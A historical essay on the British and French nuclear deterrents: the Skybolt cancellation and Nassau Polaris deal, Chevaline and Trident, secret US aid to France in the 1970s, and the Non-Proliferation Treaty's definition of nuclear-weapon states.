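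The affair puzzled Kennedy so much that in March 1963 he commissioned a report on it from the political scientist Richard Neustadt. He read it that November and gave it to his wife, telling her it would show what his life was like. In a memo written in the summer of 1964, Neustadt (1964) described "another 'Skybolt'" as a case in which two sides with a real difference of interest make it worse by misreading each other's pressures and procedures.

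The records from Nassau support this diagnosis. Kennedy admitted that he had not realised how strongly the British would react. He could not understand why they were surprised, since they had their own scientists at the Douglas factory where Skybolt was being built. But those scientists had apparently been reporting that the trouble was political, and Macmillan had put earlier doubts down to the rumours that rival firms and services always spread. Better communication would probably have avoided the public row, but it would not have removed the underlying conflict, because Britain wanted a national force and American policy was to discourage such forces.

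### The bargaining at Nassau

When the leaders met on 19 December, Kennedy offered to share the remaining cost of Skybolt equally, a larger offer than Thorneycroft had received in London. He argued that Britain would get a system worth $500 million for about $100 million. He thought even an imperfect missile could deter the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, since some twenty missiles in Cuba had deterred the United States two months earlier. Macmillan did not want a weapon that the Americans had publicly called late, expensive and unreliable. He also turned down Hound Dog, because it was hard to fit to British aircraft and, even after modification, would have cleared the runway by only eighteen inches at take-off.

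Macmillan wanted Polaris, and he argued that it made no difference in principle whether a ballistic missile came from the air or the sea. He said Britain should be able to switch horses if one was lame. Kennedy answered that these were two different races, because Skybolt would have lasted only as long as the bombers, until about 1970, whereas Polaris would keep Britain a nuclear power for much longer. Kennedy's advisers on Europe all warned that a special deal for Britain would anger France and increase West German pressure for a nuclear role. Lord Home, the foreign secretary, replied that a row with France would do NATO far less damage than a rift between Britain and the United States.

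They also disagreed about what a multilateral force would be. Under Secretary of State George Ball had in mind a force with crews of mixed nationality, from which no country could withdraw its contribution. Macmillan saw little point in supplying one sailor out of fifteen. He would contribute every British Polaris submarine, provided that the British government could take them back in an emergency like the one in 1940.

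Macmillan said that Britain had to stay "in the nuclear club" or he would resign, and Kennedy would face "a permanent series of Gaitskells", a reference to the leader of the Labour opposition. If the talks failed, he said, Britain could build its own missiles and conventionally powered submarines within about six years. This would require higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, and he warned that it would cause a deep rift with the United States. He did not threaten the American submarine base at Holy Loch, saying the Americans could stay because he would not do anything petty. He also blamed himself for Britain's position, saying he should have gone on developing the British missile.

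Macmillan was even franker the next morning. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him calling the whole thing "ridiculous", since seven or eight British units would add nothing to an American arsenal that could already blow up the world. He said Britain wanted them partly to keep up with the Joneses and partly so as not to be a satellite. He also wanted a way to answer threats Britain might face alone, such as Khrushchev's talk of rockets during the Suez crisis or Iraq's claim to Kuwait in 1961. Kennedy said he assumed Britain did not intend to use nuclear weapons against the Iraqi leader. Macmillan rejected the first American draft and insisted on the words "supreme national interest". He said that without agreement, Britain would have to undertake "an agonizing reappraisal" of its military and political policies.

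Kennedy gave way on the wording, though the records do not show exactly why. He told Macmillan that he placed great value on the relationship with Britain, and both Macmillan and Home had told him what damage a quarrel might do. Macmillan's fall would also have removed a leader who supported the United States and wanted to take Britain into the Common Market. Macmillan's warnings probably won less than the usual account suggests, because McNamara had thought of offering Polaris on multilateral terms nine days earlier. At Nassau, Macmillan gained the right to take the weapons back.

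### The "supreme national interests" exception

The two leaders published their terms on 21 December. Under paragraph 8 of The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, the United States would supply Polaris missiles, without warheads, "on a continuing basis". Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. It would assign the force to NATO, with targets set under NATO plans, and use it to defend the alliance in all circumstances except where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake".

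The exception left Britain in control of the force, because Britain alone would judge when its supreme interests were at stake. Nobody defined "supreme interests", though Macmillan had found the alternative, "dire emergency", too hard to pin down. In a real nuclear crisis almost any threat to Britain would qualify, so the assignment to NATO would bind Britain mainly when it was least likely to want to act alone.

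In return, Kennedy got a promise that both governments would use their "best endeavors" to create a multilateral NATO nuclear force, to which the United States would contribute at least as much as Britain. He could therefore present the sale as a step away from national nuclear forces. He offered France similar terms, but President de Gaulle refused them. In January 1963 de Gaulle also vetoed Britain's entry to the Common Market, citing Britain's dependence on the United States as one of his reasons. Macmillan had assured Kennedy that a missile deal would not affect the entry negotiations.

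The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement on 6 April 1963. A letter of the same date, reproduced in Hansard (1963), repeated both the exception and the promise of a multilateral force. Britain never kept that promise in the way Kennedy had hoped. According to Baylis in *The UK and the Origins of Non-Proliferation Treaty*, British military leaders thought mixed crews unsound, and in 1963 Thorneycroft proposed a multilateral force of existing aircraft and missiles that excluded Polaris. In June 1964 Neustadt found that everyone he met in London brought up the multilateral force, usually with curses. By the end of 1966 NATO had settled for a committee in which allies would consult about nuclear planning.

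The deal also survived a change of government. Before the 1964 election, Labour's new leader, Harold Wilson, argued that Britain's nuclear force was neither independent, since it relied on the United States, nor a deterrent, since it lacked credibility. He promised to renegotiate Nassau. The Conservative prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home (the former Lord Home), said that nuclear weapons let Britain take part in decisions on war and peace "by right". Wilson won and kept the submarines. As Baylis explains, his plan for an Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would have combined British and American forces under a joint veto, served partly to distract attention from his promise to renegotiate.

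### Chevaline and Trident

The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968, and since 1969 Britain has always kept at least one armed submarine at sea. Each of the four boats carried sixteen American missiles with British warheads. Britain paid the price of the missiles plus 5 per cent towards American research and development, far less than developing its own missile would have cost.

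By then the Soviet Union was building defences against ballistic missiles around Moscow. British governments wanted to be sure the force could still destroy the city, even with only one submarine at sea. The US Navy adopted a new missile, Poseidon, which could send several warheads to separate targets, but Britain kept Polaris and redesigned the part that carried the warheads. This project, Chevaline, replaced the three warheads on each missile with two tougher ones and a set of decoys. Successive governments hid the project from Parliament until January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, disclosed that it would cost about £1 billion. Chevaline entered service in 1982.

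Chevaline showed that Britain could do difficult and original work on an American missile, but it also left Britain with a weapon that nobody else used. As the Americans retired their own Polaris missiles, Britain had to pay for new rocket motors as the only remaining customer. The arrangement, which had been cheap mainly because Britain shared a production line with the US Navy, became expensive once the two navies used different missiles.

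Margaret Thatcher's government took care not to repeat this. In July 1980 it agreed to buy the first version of Trident, Polaris's successor. President Reagan then chose a larger version, Trident II, for the US Navy, and Britain changed its order to match in March 1982. The two governments extended the Polaris Sales Agreement to cover the purchase and kept the Nassau exception. Britain also decided to have its missiles serviced at the American base at Kings Bay, Georgia, instead of at its own depot in Scotland. These decisions each saved money by tying the British force more closely to the American one. The first Trident patrol took place in 1994.

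### What is British and what is American today

Britain withdrew its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, so its whole nuclear force now depends on Trident. The work divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the force | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Order to fire | The Prime Minister alone | None |
| Submarines | Design, construction and crews | Missile launch equipment; joint design of the missile compartment for the next class |
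| Warheads | Manufacture and maintenance at Aldermaston and Burghfield | The original design and some non-nuclear parts |
| Missiles | The right to 58 from a shared pool | Manufacture, storage and major servicing |
| Test launches | Submarine and crew | The test range off Florida |

The government's claim of independence concerns the first row, where it is strong. Britain can fire the missiles without an American code. They steer by their own instruments and the stars, so they would still work if the Americans switched off their navigation satellites. Each submarine also carries a sealed letter from the Prime Minister with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed.

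Critics such as Dombey focus on the other rows, above all Britain's reliance on American missiles. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, dates the loss of independence earlier, arguing that the 1958 agreement ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent. That goes too far if independence includes the decision to fire, which Macmillan risked the whole deal to keep, but it is harder to dispute as a judgment about supply.

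### If American support stopped

If the United States withdrew completely, a submarine already on patrol could still fire its missiles, but Britain could not exchange missiles that needed major servicing, and spare parts would begin to run out. The submarines due to replace the present ones in the 2030s would have no assured supply of missiles.

Estimates differ on how long the British force would last without American help, partly because much of the evidence is secret. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent inquiry led by senior politicians from three parties, judged that if the United States ended all cooperation, the force would probably survive for months rather than years. A gradual or partial withdrawal would give Britain longer, especially if it kept the missiles already on its submarines. But developing a new missile would almost certainly take many years, and Britain has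 not built a long-range ballistic missile for its own forces since it gave up Blue Streak.

In one respect Britain was safer in 1962 than it is today. Losing Skybolt did not disarm it, because the V-bombers were in service with British bombs and would remain useful for several years. Macmillan could also plausibly threaten to build a replacement. A prime minister facing a similar cancellation today would have no second system to fall back on. In another respect Britain's position is stronger now, because the missiles are already in British hands and the US Navy relies on the same type. Skybolt was a failing project that the Americans no longer needed.

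The government answers critics that such a break is very unlikely and that full self-sufficiency would cost far more. Its recent decisions include steps towards both self-sufficiency and reliance on the United States. In June 2025 it promised £15 billion for its warhead programme, including a new British-made warhead. The same month, it announced the purchase of twelve American F-35A aircraft to join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied pilots would carry American bombs that remain under American control. The aircraft would give Britain a second way to take part in nuclear operations, but only with Washington's consent.

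The likelihood of a break also depends on why the United States might pull back from Europe. Hoell considers a future in which it sharply reduces its nuclear protection of allies because it lacks either the political will or the military capacity. If American forces were merely overstretched by having to deter Russia and China at once, Washington would have good reason to keep supplying an ally that could share the work. If Washington lacked the will to protect its allies, it might also stop supplying missiles. Britain would then lose American protection and the means of replacing it at the same time, although Bull argued for a British force as insurance against losing that protection.

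## France's independent bomb and the secret American help of the 1970s

France designed and built its own warheads, missiles and submarines, and turned down the Polaris missiles Kennedy offered after Nassau. Unlike Britain, it did not need American consent to keep its force going. But from about 1970 American officials helped France improve its missiles and, more cautiously, its warheads, and both governments kept this secret for nearly twenty years.

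### From exclusion to the first test

French physicists were among the leaders in nuclear research when the Second World War began. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and three colleagues secretly filed patents on the chain reaction. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017) recounts that early in 1940 a French banker bought the world's entire supply of heavy water, which some reactors need, from a Norwegian plant. When Germany invaded France, Joliot-Curie's collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski took the heavy water to England, where scientists used it to show that a self-sustaining chain reaction was possible.

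The French state gained little from this work. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 left France out of the wartime project. Hoell points out that the Americans could hardly have brought in a country under German control, but de Gaulle took the agreement as a deliberate exclusion. The Americans certainly did exclude France deliberately later. *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program* (Richelson, 2006) describes how an Allied unit seized German physicists and an experimental reactor in April 1945 from an area that French forces were about to control. French scientists who had worked on the wartime project in Canada could tell their colleagues at home only about their own work.

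In October 1945 de Gaulle, then head of the provisional government, created an atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA). Its tasks included national defence, but Joliot-Curie, who ran its scientific work, wanted only peaceful research. He lost his post in 1950 after saying publicly that French scientists would refuse to make a bomb. Two years later parliament approved a five-year plan for reactors at Marcoule, in the south, that would produce plutonium as well as some electricity, so France could prepare to make a weapon before deciding whether to have one.

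The decision came in stages. In December 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France called ministers and experts together to discuss a bomb, and preparatory work began soon afterwards. At the end of 1956 Guy Mollet's government authorised a prototype, although it had offered to renounce nuclear weapons if there was an early disarmament agreement. In April 1957 the aircraft maker Dassault received a contract for a prototype Mirage IV bomber. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard did not formally order a nuclear test until 11 April 1958, weeks before the Fourth Republic collapsed and de Gaulle returned to power.

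De Gaulle therefore inherited the bomb that people usually credit him with. In *Unfit for purpose*, a critical study based partly on newly opened archives, Pelopidas and Philippe (2021) conclude that engineers and officials chose the weapons first and that the strategy came later. In November 1961, after France had ordered fifty bombers, the head of its armed forces told the prime minister that none of the service chiefs had made a worthwhile study of which weapons the country needed.

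France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. At 60 to 70 kilotons, it was about four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The first armed Mirage IV bomber went on alert in 1964. France's first successful hydrogen bomb test came on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. Britain had taken about five years to make the same step and China less than three. France was slower partly because the authorities gave the work little support. French scientists found the right design only in 1967, and they may have had some foreign help. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the French weapon, recalls that a journalist approached him in 1996 after learning that Britain had provided secret information about hydrogen bombs, but Billaud could not help him without breaking an oath of secrecy.

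### Two lessons from Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the mostly British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, which gave them a pretext to send troops to the canal. As the troops landed in early November, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent both governments letters hinting at rocket attacks. The pound was falling, and the United States refused to support it until Britain agreed to a ceasefire. Britain gave in on 6 November, and the French, who were fighting under British command, had to stop too.

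British leaders concluded that they could not risk another open break with Washington. Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, set about repairing relations, and within eighteen months he had secured the Mutual Defence Agreement. The French concluded that the Americans would abandon an ally when their interests differed and that the British would follow the Americans. Mollet's government authorised the prototype bomb within weeks of the ceasefire. It also pressed ahead with the European Common Market, which Britain declined to join at the time.

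Suez gave France good reason to doubt its allies, but it was weaker evidence that a bomb would have helped, because Britain already had one and still had to withdraw. Francis Perrin, who had succeeded Joliot-Curie at the CEA, made this point to de Gaulle in a top-secret note in July 1959. He cited Suez as proof that a state could not use atomic weapons in minor wars, even to resist outside pressure, and warned that a small French arsenal risked creating "a dangerous illusion of force and independence".

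Kennedy later drew the opposite conclusion. In December 1962 he invited the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, to lunch on his yacht at Palm Beach. Alphand (1962), in *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville*, reported that Kennedy used Suez to explain how Polaris could help a country acting alone. If the Soviet Union threatened France or Britain with missiles, Kennedy said, they could threaten Moscow or Kiev in return. Polaris would have given the two countries a reply to the Soviet letters of 1956, but it could not have made Eisenhower lend Britain money during the run on the pound.

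### The three-power proposal of 1958

On returning to power, de Gaulle first sought a share in directing the Western alliance. On 17 September 1958 he sent Eisenhower and Macmillan a memorandum, published with its covering letter as *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (de Gaulle 1958). He thought the American landings in Lebanon that summer and a crisis over islands held by Taiwan had shown that France could be drawn into wars it had no part in deciding. He argued that NATO covered too small an area, since events in Africa or the Middle East directly affected Europe. America had also lost the atomic monopoly that once seemed to justify leaving defence decisions to Washington.

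De Gaulle proposed a new organisation that would operate worldwide and include France as a direct member. It would make joint decisions on political questions affecting world security. It would also draw up strategic plans, above all for using nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. Regional commands for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean would come under it. He added that France would not develop its role in NATO any further without such an organisation, and might invoke the North Atlantic Treaty's revision clause.

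France asked for a share in nuclear decisions seventeen months before it had a bomb. Its proposal would have made it the equal of the United States and Britain in planning, whatever the size of its arsenal. Even Britain no longer had a general veto over American nuclear weapons. The Americans also understood de Gaulle to want technical help. In the 1959 *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*, Dillon listed nuclear cooperation among de Gaulle's basic demands and advised that Washington was "unwilling or unable" to meet them fully.

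Eisenhower let American, British and French diplomats hold talks on Africa and the Far East rather than reject the proposal outright, but this small concession did not satisfy de Gaulle. He gave his fullest answer almost two years later, in the August 1960 *Letter From President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle*. He explained that the United States had defence arrangements with forty-three countries and that smaller states would no longer let larger ones speak for them. He asked whether France meant to speak for the other continental members of NATO, and whether it was wise to weaken his ties with the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. He had been blunter that month on the telephone to his secretary of state, Christian Herter. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Herter*, he wondered how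 offending the Germans and Italians could strengthen the alliance.

Eisenhower also saw a contradiction in the French position. De Gaulle refused to put French forces under a joint NATO command because this would take away France's national identity, yet he wanted a three-power group that could impose decisions on everyone else. The objection is a good one, but it also applied to the United States, which led the joint command while keeping its own strategic forces outside it, an exception de Gaulle wanted for France too.

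By then de Gaulle had begun to act on the threat in his memorandum. In 1959 he withdrew French naval units from NATO command in the Mediterranean, and in November he announced an independent nuclear force in a speech to officers at the École Militaire in Paris. In *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, written the same month, he assured Eisenhower that he did not doubt American sincerity, but said that French defence planning had to allow for future unknowns. In 1966 he took France out of NATO's integrated command altogether.

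### Why Polaris was worth less to France

Kennedy's government did not want France to have nuclear weapons, and it ruled out helping the French to acquire them in the same April 1961 directive in which it hoped Britain would give up its deterrent. After agreeing to sell Polaris to Macmillan at Nassau, however, Kennedy offered de Gaulle similar terms. He told Alphand that the crews would be entirely French and that France could decide on its own to fire the missiles if its paramount interests were at stake. He hoped the offer would also discourage other allies from building their own forces, especially West Germany, which would get a share in a multilateral force instead. Alphand doubted that this would satisfy the Germans for long.

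The same terms were worth much less to France than to Britain, and an offer of equal value would have had to include more than missiles. Britain already had thermonuclear warheads and an American submarine reactor, while France had no nuclear submarine and was more than five years away from its first hydrogen bomb. Time's *France*, published in January 1963, reported that the existing French warheads weighed 1,543 pounds, twice what a Polaris missile could carry. France would almost certainly have needed American help to make them smaller, and Kennedy could not offer that without major changes to the law.

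De Gaulle gave his answer at a press conference on 14 January 1963, where he also vetoed Britain's entry to the Common Market. *Political union of Europe* (von Merkatz, 1964) includes an English text. He said that buying Polaris would be no use when France had neither submarines to launch it nor warheads to arm it, and that by the time France had both, it would probably have missiles of its own. The first French missile submarine went on patrol in 1972, four years after the first British one, and it carried French missiles.

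De Gaulle also refused in principle to place French weapons in a multilateral force under an American commander, even with a right to take them back. He asked how France could exercise that right in the middle of a nuclear war, when pulling one part out of a complicated joint force might paralyse the rest. Macmillan had fought hard for the same right three weeks earlier. Britain could rely on it more easily because its submarines would keep British crews and communications, but Kennedy had promised Alphand the same for France. De Gaulle either disbelieved the promise or did not want his deterrent to depend on it.

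De Gaulle may have given up the chance of a better offer. Kennedy had acknowledged to Alphand that France was in a different position from Britain, and the ambassador came away thinking American policy on nuclear help could change. That possibility faded over the summer of 1963. In August, Ball (1963) argued to Kennedy in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that helping the French programme was against American interests.

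### How a weak state could deter a strong one

French strategists argued that a few dozen bombers could protect the country from a superpower through *dissuasion du faible au fort*, the deterrence of the strong by the weak. France had to threaten more damage than its conquest was worth, but it did not have to be able to win a nuclear war or do as much damage as it suffered. People commonly sum up de Gaulle's version as being able to tear an arm off the aggressor.

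The reasoning can be written as a condition:

p × L > V

*p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that France will retaliate successfully, *L* is the damage the attacker would then suffer, and *V* is what it expects to gain by attacking. The attack is not worthwhile if the expected damage, *pL*, is greater than *V*. All the numbers in the following table are invented, and damage and gain are in the same arbitrary units.

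| Invented case | p | L | p × L | V | Does attacking France pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French force as planned | 20% | 60 | 12 | 10 | No |
| French force after Soviet air defences improve | 12% | 60 | 7.2 | 10 | Yes |
| American promise that Moscow half believes | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | No |
| American promise that Moscow hardly believes | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | Yes |

The first row shows why a small force might be enough. An attacker would gain less from defeating France than from defeating the United States, so less damage would outweigh the gain. The two American rows show that the argument also depends on distrust of the United States. American retaliation would be so destructive that even a 2 per cent chance of it protects France better than the French force does. De Gaulle argued that the chance had become very small. He said in January 1963 that once Soviet missiles could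 reach American cities, nobody could know whether or how the Americans would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe.

The chance of successful retaliation is the product of several other chances. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the French force has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a first strike and a 50 per cent chance of getting through Soviet defences, and that there is an 80 per cent chance the president gives the order. Multiplying these gives the 20 per cent in the first row. If the chance of getting through falls to 30 per cent, the result is the 12 per cent in the second row, and the deterrent fails even though France has as many bombs as before.

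General Gallois, the best-known theorist of the doctrine, thought that such estimates overstated what deterrence required. In his view, an attacker would hold back unless it was certain to escape unacceptable damage. In the formula, this means treating *L* as so large that almost any *p* is enough to deter. But he accepted that the retaliatory force had to survive an attack, so even his version depended on the quality of the weapons.

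Robert McNamara attacked the idea at a NATO meeting in Athens in May 1962. He said that firing a small force at a great power's cities would be "tantamount to suicide", so its owner was more likely to back down in a crisis than to use it. He added that a vulnerable force might invite a first strike if the enemy thought its owner could use it independently. This is a problem for the formula, because having the weapons can increase *V* by making their destruction one of the gains from attacking. France could answer this objection only with weapons that an enemy could not find, which meant submarines.

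### The first French force

The bombers of the 1960s met these conditions poorly. In 1959 the French air staff had assumed a joint attack with the United States and Britain on twenty Soviet cities. France would be responsible for two of them, which would take about forty bombers. An attack by France alone would take at least 316, which the staff did not consider credible. France later built about forty bombs, and by 1968 it had 36 front-line aircraft.

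The Mirage IVs were also smaller than the aircraft planners had in mind in early 1959, because the larger version would have cost too much and might have needed American engines. To extend their range, France asked McNamara for refuelling tankers in July 1962, and he agreed to sell twelve, although he had condemned small nuclear forces two months earlier. Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that the tankers were not enough, because a Mirage IV would still have had some 1,350 miles to fly to Moscow after refuelling and carried fuel for about 860 at most.

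De Gaulle had told his ministers that France must be able to kill between a quarter and half of the Russian population, or as many Russians as there were Frenchmen, which meant roughly 30 to 60 million people. According to Pelopidas and Philippe, one of the early bombs would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a large Soviet city. Forty bombs that all reached different cities would therefore have killed about five million people at most. That was perhaps enough to deter, but it was far below de Gaulle's standard.

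In private, French officials often described a different purpose. Alphand wrote to his foreign minister in May 1962 that the force was mainly intended to trigger the use of American weapons without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle told his minister Alain Peyrefitte in 1963 that it was "the starter". If France used its bombs first, the Soviet reply might force the United States to join in. This independent force would give France influence over American decisions, but its military value would still come from the American arsenal.

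Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that France had no credible or independent deterrent before 1974, when its third missile submarine entered service and a continuous patrol became possible. According to other accounts, the bombers could reach most of their targets and return. The historians Dominique Mongin and Maurice Vaïsse have published a reply to the study. McGeorge Bundy, who as Kennedy's adviser thought the force would endanger everyone including the French, wrote in 1988 that by 1969 it was comparable to Britain's. The range figures are hard to dismiss, but a Soviet planner could not be certain that every aircraft would fail. The force's critics also have less direct evidence of what Soviet leaders believed than of what French, British and American officials believed.

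### What the United States shared

American presidents had opposed the French force for a decade. They feared that it would encourage West Germany to want its own. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *French Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities* (1968) notes that they also suspected France of helping Israel's nuclear programme. In April 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, that France had not asked for help, and the two agreed to tell each other if it did.

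In January 1970 France asked the Pentagon for help with its ballistic missiles. Nixon raised military cooperation with Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, when Pompidou visited the United States the next month. That December a National Security Council staff study, *NSSM 100* (1970, Wilson Center Digital Archive), reviewed the French requests and the existing limits on American help. In March 1971 Kissinger sent Nixon recommendations on advanced computers, missile technology and nuclear safety. He favored limited help with the first two, according to summaries in the archive's *French Nuclear History*. By December 1974 a Pentagon memorandum, *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program* (Walsh, 1974), was reviewing the help so far and ways to expand it.

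Much of the help concerned missiles. Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (2011) that it included work on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, on protecting those vehicles, and on fitting several warheads to one missile. The United States is also believed to have told France what the missile defences around Moscow could do. The two countries discussed how to prevent nuclear accidents and how to move from atmospheric testing, which France ended in 1974, to underground testing.

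Help with the warheads themselves was more delicate because American law restricted it. Officials used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their work or plans and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the right track, without handing over a design. The History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) compares this to the game of twenty questions.

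A plain "no" from an expert can save a laboratory years of work. Suppose the laboratory has eight possible approaches to a problem and only one will succeed. If it can ask the expert whether the right one is in a given half of those remaining, three answers will identify it. Without the expert, it might try seven approaches that fail, each of which could take years. The French had to know enough to ask good questions, so the method was useful only to a country with an advanced programme of its own.

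### Why Nixon and Kissinger changed the policy

American officials had concluded that the United States could no longer stop the French force and might as well have a stake in it. Tertrais lists three benefits they expected: a stronger Western deterrent against the Soviet Union, more knowledge of French weapons, and a France firmly tied to the West. De Gaulle's departure made it easier to help. France's 1968 hydrogen bomb test probably did too, since refusing help could no longer keep France from becoming a thermonuclear power.

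Kissinger also wanted leverage. He hoped to make the French "drool" for nuclear aid, according to a summary of the documents in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Time Line May 26, 2011* (2011). A supplier can keep a recipient cooperative by releasing help a little at a time. France was better able than Britain to resist this pressure because it could continue without American help, though more slowly and at greater cost.

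Both governments had reasons to keep the help secret. The United States was urging other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, and French leaders had told their voters that France depended on nobody. The French also seem to have asked the Americans not to tell the British. Documents published in 2011 by William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, suggest that the Americans told them anyway.

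### The dispute over the law

The Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the programme in May 1989 in a *Foreign Policy* article, *The Covert French Connection*. He dated its start to 1973 from interviews with former officials, but Burr's documents later moved this back to 1970–71. Ullman approved of the policy, which he thought had strengthened NATO's deterrent and repaired some of the damage of 1966. But he wrote that it had "almost certainly" broken American law, because the 1958 changes to the Atomic Energy Act had in effect reserved weapon help for Britain.

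President George H. W. Bush's administration confirmed the cooperation within a day and denied that it was illegal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that officials traced it to the 1961 agreement with France, which was suspended in 1966 and revived in 1972. They rejected the word "covert," arguing that both governments knew about the exchanges and that the exchanges involved no intelligence work. This argument did not address whether Congress and the public knew, although an administration might be expected to hide a breach of the law from them.

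The administration had the better case on missiles. The "substantial progress" rule of 1958 did not cover information about delivery systems, and Ullman himself conceded that much of the technology was unclassified. Its case on negative guidance was weaker, because telling a weapon scientist that his idea is wrong may be the kind of help the 1961 agreement excluded. By 1970 France could plausibly have met the "substantial progress" rule, but the government had not made a new agreement on that basis.

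Tertrais, who thinks the policy was wise, accepts that Washington may have violated the spirit of American law and at times the letter. In 1985 the two governments amended the 1961 agreement to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities. He says the amendment brought the cooperation into line with American law, which implies that some of it had not complied before.

### How independent France remained

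Pelopidas and Philippe regard French independence as largely a myth, at least until 1974. They point out that, besides the tankers, France relied on American patents and know-how for the guidance system of its first land-based missiles. French crews used British and American ranges to test their defences against Soviet radar. In 1974 American intelligence gave French planners the exact positions of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles.

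Tertrais, however, judges that France remained more independent than Britain ever was in technology, industry and operations. He writes that, as far as anyone knows, the Americans never gave France a warhead design or anything else it could not have developed itself. He adds that the warhead exchanges later became much more reciprocal, while the missile help seems always to have gone from the United States to France. French historians, including Vaïsse, Georges-Henri Soutou, Pierre Melandri and Vincent Nouzille, had been writing about the cooperation for about twenty years before Burr published his documents, so it was hardly a secret in France by then.

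France's independence in procurement is better judged by what it built when the Americans refused to help. In the 1960s they withheld warhead secrets and blocked the sale of large computers to the French weapons laboratory, and in 1966 they suspended the limited exchanges under the 1961 agreement. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 and sent its first missile submarine on patrol in 1972. Both took a long time and a lot of money, and both came before American help could have made much difference. Britain has never had to manage Polaris or Trident without American help.

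France had foreign help, but it got most of it after showing that it could proceed on its own. Its legal position also mattered. Tertrais notes that France and Britain were the only formal American allies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear powers. France held that status for more than twenty years before joining the treaty in 1992.

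## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the legal rank of nuclear-weapon state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons divides its members into two classes, nuclear-weapon states and all others. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. The *Editorial Preface* (2026) to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' treaty handbook counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal is still legally contested.

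The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Britain and France a legal rank based on their possession of nuclear weapons. Both have since had to justify that rank to governments that promised never to build such weapons.

### The definition and its date

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

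The definition does not depend on the size of a state's arsenal, so Britain has the same legal status as Russia, whose stockpile is almost twenty times as large. On a literal reading, Britain would remain a nuclear-weapon state even if it scrapped Trident, because it exploded a bomb in 1952. South Africa, which built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, is classed as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

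The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after its cutoff for a first nuclear test, so no other state could ever qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. India first tested in 1974 and cannot qualify whatever it builds.

Admitting India as a nuclear-weapon state would require amending the treaty. Under Article VIII, a majority of all the parties must approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites. Britain and France can therefore each block a sixth nuclear-weapon state, as can any non-nuclear party on the board at the time.

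### What each class promised

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them | Must not receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help to make them |
| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | The same duty |
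| VIII | Each can block an amendment | Can block an amendment only while on the IAEA board |

Article I bars the United States from giving a complete nuclear weapon to any recipient, including Britain, but its ban on helping others make weapons covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States can therefore share warhead designs with Britain's weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, whereas the same help to Germany or Japan would break the treaty. France also met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state in the 1970s, so the secret American advice to its weapon scientists raised problems under American law but not under Article I. For a country whose force depends on a supplier, this exemption is probably the most useful privilege of the rank.

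Article VI is much looser. It requires negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, and it sets no deadline for either. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty by suing Britain in 2014. Two years later the judges split evenly, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when it began. The court never ruled whether Britain was meeting its obligation. France avoided a similar case because it had not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

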